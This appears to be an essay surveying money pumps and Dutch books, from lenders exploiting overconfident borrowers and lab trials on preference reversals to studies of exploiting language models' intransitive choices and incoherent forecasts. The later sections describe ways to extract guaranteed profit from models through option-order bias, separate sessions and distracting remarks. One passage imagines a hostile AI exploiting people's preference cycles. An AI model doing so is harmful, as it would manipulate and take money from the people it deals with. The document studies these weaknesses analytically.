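Naif can turn to another trader on day 2. A borrower who has signed an exclusive contract cannot, and lenders can make use of this. Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka, in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, describe a model in which a customer borrows an amount c and repays q in period 1 and r in period 2. Let k(q) and k(r) be how much these repayments hurt her. When she signs, she wants to maximise

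c − k(q) − k(r)

In period 1, though, she gives the last payment only a fraction β of its full weight, so she is tempted to put off repaying.

For example, suppose k(x) is x²/2, β is 1/2, and the interest rate is zero. Competing lenders offer a sophisticated borrower the contract she judges best when she signs. She borrows 2, repays 1 in each period, and is better off by 2 − ½ − ½ = 1. The contract gives her no other way to repay, so it also solves her self-control problem.

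If a borrower overestimates her self-control, lenders offer her a loan of 3 with two ways to repay. She can pay 1.73 in period 1 and nothing later, or 1 in period 1 and 2 in period 2. She signs because she expects to choose the first option, which is a bargain. In period 1, the second option looks just as good to her, so a tiny extra incentive gets her to take it. She then repays the whole 3, and her real benefit, after subtracting the costs to her of the two payments, is 3 − ½ − 2 = ½.

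The lender breaks even in both cases, because competition forces it to spend its later gains on a more attractive loan. But the borrower loses half the benefit she could have had. Fang and Wu (2020), in *Consumer Vulnerability and Behavioral Biases*, measure vulnerability by what biased consumers lose in equilibrium, a measure that is more informative here than the lender's zero profit.

A lender without competitors would also profit from the overconfident borrower's lack of foresight. With these numbers, it could earn 1.5 from her and 1 from the sophisticated borrower, if each borrower's only alternative is not to borrow.

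In the simplest version of the model, the lender knows both the borrower's β and what the borrower believes it to be. The lender needs to know β to set the repayments, but it can offer the same contract to anyone who overestimates their β, even slightly. A borrower who is almost sophisticated may therefore lose as much as one who is completely naive.

The lender also has to keep rivals away after the customer signs. If another lender could advance her 1.73 in period 1, she could repay the original loan on the cheap terms and owe the new lender much less than 2 in period 2. The first lender would then lose 1.27. As with Naif, competition fully protects the customer only if rival lenders are available each time she chooses.

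### Fees that rivals have no reason to expose

A firm can also profit from something the customer overlooks. Laibson found a printer for $29.99 that would cost about $2,400 to use for four years at 500 pages a month. In a study he cites, only 3% of buyers said they had known the price of ink per page when they bought their printer.

Telling customers about such costs may not help a rival win them. Laibson explains why, using a bank account with hidden fees. Suppose an account costs the bank $100 to provide, half the customers are naive and pay $60 in fees they didn't expect, and the rest go to $10 worth of trouble to avoid the fees. Competition then brings the price of opening an account down to $70. Naive customers pay $130 in total, while sophisticated ones give up $80, counting their effort.

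A new bank could advertise an account for $100 with no hidden fees. But a naive customer who understood the advertisement would do better to stay at her old bank and avoid its fees, paying only $80 in total. So the new bank would pay to educate customers without gaining any. The old bank needs to know what share of its customers are naive, but not which ones. The money it takes from naive customers goes to the sophisticated ones.

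Some firms do keep a profit. Suppose an account costs $20 to provide and every genuine customer pays $60 in hidden fees. Competing banks should be willing to pay people up to $40 to open one. But Heidhues and colleagues point out that this would attract people who don't want an account. If they can avoid the fees with $10 of effort, any bonus above $10 attracts them. If there are enough of these people, the banks offer only $10 and earn $30 from each genuine customer. The threat of being exploited by bonus hunters keeps the banks from competing away their profits.

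Firms may be able to find naive customers without inspecting each one. According to Laibson's summary of a 2018 study by Hong Ru and Antoinette Schoar, credit card companies send less educated people offers with lower introductory rates and much higher late fees.

### When the price itself misleads

In Laibson and Yariv's model, customers know what prices will be, but many real buyers guess, and some base their guesses on how other people have done. Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, study people who ask someone who has already bought a lottery ticket, and buy one themselves if that person's experience was good.

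Suppose a ticket costs $10 and pays a cent more than that with probability p, and that winning even a cent counts as a good experience. A share p of the people who ask will hear from a winner and buy. The seller keeps about $10 × (1 − p) per ticket, so the average profit from each person who asks is

$10 × p(1 − p)

This is highest, at about $2.50, when p is 1/2. The seller needs to know only how people decide. Someone who asked ten previous buyers and added up their results would buy only if all ten had won, which happens about one time in a thousand.

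Rubinstein and Spiegler show that people who copy one lucky buyer can also lose money through speculative trade in an asset with no value of its own. Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, had argued that traders with rational expectations would not speculate like this unless they started with different beliefs or used the market as insurance. Those who copy a lucky buyer don't have rational expectations, so an open market protects them less than it protects Naif.

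Elm Wealth's *Extrapolators Beware the Money Pump* (2026) describes a similar victim, an investor called Mr. X who expects recent returns to continue. Two traders, Ping and Pong, take him through a round of trades that returns the share price to its starting point but leaves his portfolio at $198.85, a loss of $1.15. After 1,000 rounds they have 99.7% of his money.

### Stock, interest and waiting

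Ping and Pong earn less each round because they take about 0.58% of Mr. X's remaining wealth each time. If a round cost them 10 cents to run, they would stop after about 420 rounds and leave him with roughly $17.

Interest can stop a pump much sooner. The forum post *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* presents an argument about prices that allow no sure profit, and acknowledges that the argument assumes free borrowing through short sales, in which a trader sells something borrowed and returns it later. Real short sales cost interest. Suppose an exploiter has to hold $1,000 of goods to earn a $1 fee. At 5% a year, the interest is about 14 cents a day, so the pump loses money if a round takes longer than about a week.

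An exploiter can also run out of capital before she is proved right. Suppose a trader knows that a share selling for $10 is worthless. She has $80 of her own, borrows ten shares and sells them for $100. If buyers who copy each other push the price up to $18, buying the shares back will take all $180 she has. The lender is likely to demand them back at that point, and she then loses her $80 even if the price falls to zero a month later. She needs more capital to profit from more foolish buyers, because they can push the price higher before it falls.

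The power to move prices doesn't make up for inaccurate predictions either. In *Market Power, Survival and Accuracy of Predictions in Financial Markets*, Leoni models a trader who can manipulate every price in a market where people can bet on any event. Her consumption almost certainly shrinks towards zero if she doesn't predict accurately and the other traders eventually do, are as patient as she is, and have suitable preferences. She uses her power to secure larger payoffs in situations that she wrongly expects to arise.

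### Whether exploiters would make AI systems coherent

Some writers on AI expect exploitation to shape the preferences of advanced systems. A system with cyclic preferences would lose resources to anyone who found the cycle. It would then correct itself, its developers would correct it, or systems without the weakness would outcompete it. If only agents that maximise expected utility are safe from exploitation, the systems that remain should behave like expected utility maximisers. Thornley argues against this reasoning in *There are no coherence theorems*.

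Economists have used a similar argument about people. In one version Laibson describes, pumps bankrupt consumers with unusual preferences, who then play no important role in the economy. In another, pumps are rare, so the preferences behind them must be rare too. Laibson and Yariv's theorem undermines both, because competition can remove the pumps without changing the preferences. An AI system that traded only in competitive markets could therefore stay inconsistent without losing money as a result. It would face more pressure to change if it often dealt with a single powerful trader.

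The argument also assumes that safety requires expected-utility preferences. The forum post *Money pumping* argues that agents are vulnerable only to the extent that they deviate from the axioms of expected utility theory, and concludes that other decision theories are bad for one's wealth. That conclusion doesn't follow, because even if every vulnerable agent violates the axioms, some agents that violate them may be safe.

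Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, formally define invulnerability to money pumps and prove that behaviour can meet this definition and a further requirement, maximal opportunism, while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. They need two more conditions to derive a consistent ranking of options and the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence. Exploiters who eliminated every vulnerable agent could therefore leave many that don't maximise expected utility, including resolute agents and agents that follow Thornley's rule.

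One reply in the discussion of *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* suggests a reason for the gap. The axioms concern one-off preferences between two options and leave out what comes before or after. A system that acts over time may be safe from exploitation because of how it remembers and plans, which the axioms don't describe.

Yudkowsky makes a different claim, that an agent stronger than us will look coherent to us. This is easier to defend, because it requires only that people can't find a weakness the agent hasn't already found. But we can learn little from it about the agent's actual preferences. It is also hard to combine with the argument from exploitation, which depends on exploiters capable enough to find the weakness, because a system far more capable than everyone it deals with might never meet such an exploiter.

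A participant in the discussion *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* describes exploitation as a race between an exploiter looking for a cycle in the victim's preferences and a victim who also looks for it and removes it after a few losses. If it costs $50 to find a cycle that yields $1 a round, the exploiter profits only if the victim takes more than 50 rounds to notice. The participant expects a hostile AI to find people's cycles long before they could correct them, but adds that an AI with such resources might have more effective ways to gain an advantage. If the two systems are equally capable, faster computation lowers the exploiter's costs but also leaves it less time to recover them, because the victim finds the cycle sooner.

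## What happened when people and AI systems were offered pumps

In laboratory trials, experimenters have taken money from people with inconsistent preferences, but the participants soon learned to stop paying. The trials use an inconsistency called preference reversal, which Slovic and Lichtenstein first reported in 1968. Participants choose between two bets and also put a price on each. The P bet offers a large chance of a modest prize, and the $ bet offers a small chance of a large one. Many people choose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet, while few make the opposite mistake.

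Suppose someone would choose the P bet over the $ bet, but prices the P bet at $3.50 and the $ bet at $5. She then prefers the P bet (A) to the $ bet (B), the $ bet to $4 in cash (C), and $4 in cash to the P bet. An exploiter can sell her the $ bet for $5, exchange it for the P bet, and buy the P bet back for $3.50. She has lost $1.50 and holds neither bet. The exploiter has both bets back before anyone plays them, so their outcomes can't cost him anything, and he knows her prices because she has just stated them.

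### Trading against preference reversals

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (*Preference reversal and arbitrage*, 1985) brought trades of this kind into the study of reversals. Chu and Chu (*The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, 1990) put participants whose choices and prices disagreed through a cycle of losing trades. According to Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, 2007), people who repeated the same tasks and lost money at each reversal quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and their answers about new pairs of bets also became harder to exploit.

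The participants could not stop this pump by refusing a trade, because the rules held them to their stated choices and prices. They could only answer differently next time. The experiment therefore shows how fast people learn from losses, but not whether they would have foreseen them and refused to trade.

In *Rationality spillovers*, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) found that people who had faced this discipline also stopped reversing their preferences in hypothetical choices, where they could not lose money. Some of these choices involved lotteries over experiences of nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear. Participants became consistent mainly by lowering their price for the $ bet.

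Loomes and colleagues describe a later experiment by Cherry and Shogren in which hypothetical examples of money pumps had the same effect without any real losses. Participants also gave lower prices for unlikely prizes in tasks unrelated to reversals. Some may therefore have learned to quote low prices for long shots, which protects them from this pump but need not bring their prices closer to what the bets are worth to them.

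These results are discouraging for an exploiter. If he makes $1.50 from each cycle and his customers stop after a few cycles, he must keep finding new customers. Each customer he loses is also harder for the next exploiter to pump, and a rival or a consumer group could end the business by explaining how the pump works.

Inconsistencies last longer where nobody exploits them. Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets without money pumps. The gap between what people would pay for a good and what they would accept to sell it shrank with experience, but preference reversals did not decrease. This fits Laibson and Yariv's point that a market can protect people without making their preferences consistent.

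Cox and Grether earlier found fewer reversals in repeated auctions, and by the fifth auction people's bids mostly agreed with their choices. But Loomes and colleagues suspect participants were partly copying the market price. In an auction where the second-lowest seller sets the price, most sellers see a price below the one they asked. If they adjust towards it, they will lower their asking prices most for $ bets, because they are least sure what those bets are worth. Reversals would then become rarer even if nobody had learned from a mistake.

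Loomes and colleagues also doubt that we can learn much about ordinary life from the laboratory pumps, since people meet such obvious pumps only in confidence tricks. They think most people protect themselves with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, rather than by making their preferences consistent. An exploiter with a well-designed series of trades might therefore be unable to complete even the first one.

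### What a trader could take from grocery shoppers

Preferences can also look cyclic in ordinary shopping. Echenique, Lee and Shum's money pump index measures how much money an exploiter could extract from such a cycle.

| | Coffee | Tea | She buys | She pays | The other month's basket would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | $3 | $2 | 6 coffee, 2 tea | $22 | $18 |
| Month 2 | $2 | $3 | 2 coffee, 6 tea | $22 | $18 |

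In month 1 the shopper pays $4 more for the coffee basket than the tea basket would have cost. This suggests she would pay $4 to swap the tea basket for the coffee basket. In month 2 she seems willing to pay $4 for the opposite swap. An exploiter who sold her both swaps would take $8 and leave her with the basket she started with. The index is this $8 divided by the $44 she spent, or 18%.

Echenique and colleagues applied the index to two years of food purchases by 494 households, recorded at four supermarkets in a Midwestern city between 1991 and 1993. They combined the purchases into 26 periods of four weeks and looked for cycles of up to four periods. They found at least one cycle for 396 households. The average index for these households was about 6%, or $12.80 a month for a household with the average food bill of $213. Poorer, older and less educated households tended to have higher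 values.

Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, estimated the index for the same households using cycles of every length. Kader sampled cycles at random because exact averages are too hard to compute. The mean was 6.07%, almost the same as with short cycles only.

An exploiter would look for each household's most profitable cycle, not its average one. In Kader's data, the most profitable cycles average 9.4% of spending, or about $20 a month on a $213 food bill, and one household's reaches 40%.

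Nobody ran these pumps. Echenique and colleagues call their trader "a fictional character" and take no position on whether real traders would drive inconsistent consumers out of the market. To profit, a real trader would have to buy, store and deliver groceries for less than the $20, and the shopper's tastes would have to stay the same. If she wanted more coffee in month 1 and more tea in month 2, she would refuse the second exchange in month 1.

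The apparent cycles may come from errors in the price data. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, but 14% of purchases took place at other prices, mostly because of coupons. When they tested whether errors of this size could explain the cycles, they could not rule it out for any household. An exploiter who relied on these records could therefore offer exchanges that nobody would pay for.

### An adversary trained on people's choices

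Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built an exploiter that needs no theory of its victim's preferences. They trained a neural network to imitate people, using earlier participants' choices in the same task. They then trained a second network, the adversary, to steer this simulated person, and tested the adversary on real people.

In one task, people repeatedly chose between two options, and before each choice the adversary decided which options would pay. It had to assign the same number of payouts to both, but it still got people to choose its target about 70% of the time. It could do this by making the target pay when a person was likely to choose it, and using up the other option's payouts when the person was unlikely to notice them.

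This experiment falls short of a money pump because the participants didn't pay for anything they could have kept. Those who chose the target more often weren't choosing an option with fewer payouts assigned to it. The experiment also fails the equal-knowledge condition, because the adversary had information about how it was assigning the payouts that the participants lacked.

The researchers also trained an adversary for an investment game. A person hands over some money, the sum triples, and the adversary decides how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings can profit by building trust and then returning less, much as a seller can profit from a learning buyer by giving goods away first. This is closer to exploitation, but a person who gets too little back has misjudged her partner, and her preferences may still be consistent.

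The method reduces what an exploiter has to know, because the exploiter doesn't have to ask anyone for prices or find a cycle. But it requires many records of people doing the same task and a simulation accurate enough to practise on.

### Cycles in language models' choices

An exploiter can question a language model thousands of times, and the model usually remembers none of it in a new session. If the model has cyclic preferences, this makes them far easier to find than a person's.

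Most tests have found few violations of transitivity. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) reports choice experiments on ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. The models' choices were generally transitive, and violations occurred only in versions trained to chat or follow instructions.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios with stated returns and risks. The models answered with a single letter, with no chance to reason first. When a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, it usually also preferred the first to the third. Claude 4.5 Haiku did so least often, in 85.7% of cases. The other models ranged from 95.7% for Qwen 3 (8B) to 100% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 (70B).

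Even a low failure rate could be enough for a patient exploiter. Qwen 3 (14B) failed 1.7% of the time, so someone testing such chains at random would find a cycle after about 60 attempts on average. But Buchanan and Foster found that the models' instability affects their choices only when the options are almost equally attractive. An exploiter may therefore be able to charge only tiny fees.

The order of the options may be easier to exploit. When two portfolios were identical, most of the models strongly favoured one label. Buchanan and Foster note that this has no economic consequence, because the model gets the same portfolio either way. They removed the effect from their other tests by showing each pair in both orders.

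An exploiter has no reason to correct for the order in which options are listed. If a model's preference for the first option outweighed a small fee, he could repeatedly list a slightly worse portfolio first and charge for each exchange, even if the model's preferences among the portfolios contained no cycle. Buchanan and Foster did not offer the models any trades, so it is unclear how large the fee could be. Once the researchers had corrected for order, all twelve models preferred clearly better portfolios.

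Language models also show preference reversals. The blog post *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes an experiment with 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, using 28 pairs of gambles. In its example, a business asks which of two sales leads to call first. One has an 80% chance of bringing in $300, and the other a 20% chance of $1,400. The model recommends the first, but in a separate session it sets a higher selling price on the second.

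The post treats the two leads as equal in expected value, but they are worth $240 and $280 on average. It is therefore reasonable to price the second lead higher, and also to prefer the first out of caution. The model is exploitable only if it acts on both the prices and the preference. A trader could then sell it the second lead at the high price, swap that for the first, and buy the first back at the low price. The trader would need a business that let the model buy and sell leads in separate sessions without checking the total.

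Andrews (2026) reports that Chadwick and colleagues constructed Dutch books and money pumps against language models in 2025, using the models' inconsistent probabilities and intransitive preferences. Andrews also cites Tak and colleagues, who found widespread violations of the axioms of rational choice, but substantially fewer when the models reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning may thus make a model harder to exploit, as losses and warnings did for people.

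*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that any system that works by predicting the next word will always have some incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences, however much it is improved, so someone could always exploit it in principle. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't establish how much money the exploiter would make. A cycle that takes a billion questions to find and pays a hundredth of a cent, for example, is worth little.

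No one seems to have published a trial in which they told a language model the whole schedule of a pump, let it refuse each offer, and counted what it paid. The experimenter would first have to find a cycle in the model's choices, then announce the standard pump and the upfront pump. The results would help show whether the model was myopic, sophisticated or resolute. An exploiter needs to know this, and tests of separate choices can't reveal it.

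### Betting against language models' forecasts

Researchers have measured language models' vulnerability to Dutch books more precisely than their vulnerability to money pumps. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked fifteen models for the probability that a share's next daily return would fall in various ranges. Without placing any bets, they calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting at those probabilities.

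In one case, a model gave a probability of 40% to a small fall in a share, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to one or the other, although the two separate probabilities add up to only 78.33%. A trader can buy a bet on the fall and a bet on the rise, and sell a bet that one or the other will happen. If he divides a stake of $100 equally between the three bets, he makes $1.11 whatever the share does.

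The average guaranteed profit per $100 staked was 21 cents against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and $19.94 against Mistral Small 3.2. At those rates, a trader would have to stake about $480 to make $1 from the first model, but only about $5 to make $1 from the second. A fee of half a cent per dollar staked would more than cancel the average profit against GPT-OSS-120B but would barely reduce the profit against Mistral Small 3.2.

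The trader can increase his profit by choosing his questions well. Andrews and Sarkar studied this mainly with GPT-OSS-120B. Its answers became less consistent when questions linked two shares or several days, or when they included irrelevant remarks, such as "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" or a comment that the asker's phone battery was at 70%. Some of these remarks increased the possible profit about tenfold.

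Asking the model each question five times and averaging its answers helped only slightly, because 95% of the time it gave the same answer all five times. This consistency makes the errors easier to exploit, since the trader can work out his bets in one set of sessions and expect the same prices in the next.

Asking all fourteen questions together did help. The possible profit fell almost to zero, and what remained was no larger than rounding could explain. To exploit this model, a trader must therefore ask the questions in separate sessions, just as an exploiter benefits when a myopic agent considers each offer alone. But Andrews and Sarkar told the model only which forecasts they wanted, not which bets would follow, so they didn't test whether it could anticipate a Dutch book.

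Separate sessions may cause inconsistency even in a perfectly trained model. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves this for a simple case in which a model learns from two authors, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. They write equally often, but 60% of the formal text comes from the first author and 60% of the informal text from the second. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 60% when someone asks formally and 40% when someone asks informally. A trader can buy a $1 bet on the claim for 40 cents in the informal style and sell it for 60 cents in the formal style, for a guaranteed profit of 20 cents.

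More text from the same authors would not help, because the model already predicts them perfectly. Dragonevskiy accepts that a text's style is good evidence about its author. But a trader can choose any style, so his choice gives the model no evidence about whether the claim is true.

Dragonevskiy also measured this in small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their probabilities were fairly consistent within one question format, but a trader who combined formats, or asked about both a claim and its negation, could guarantee a profit of up to 15 cents per dollar staked.

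Training a model against such a trader cut the trader's profit from negations by about 99%. The improvement carried over to more complex questions that the training had not included, much as the people in Chu and Chu's experiment gave safer answers about new bets. In half the runs, however, the model avoided exploitation by giving uninformative probabilities. A model that gives every claim and its negation 50% can't lose to this trader, but its forecasts are useless. Adding a penalty for badly calibrated answers solved this problem in the smaller models.

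A trader could guarantee almost no profit against the 7-billion-parameter model, partly because the model had become almost completely certain about most claims and its answers agreed with one another. But anyone who knew which of those claims were false could still win nearly the whole stake by betting against them.
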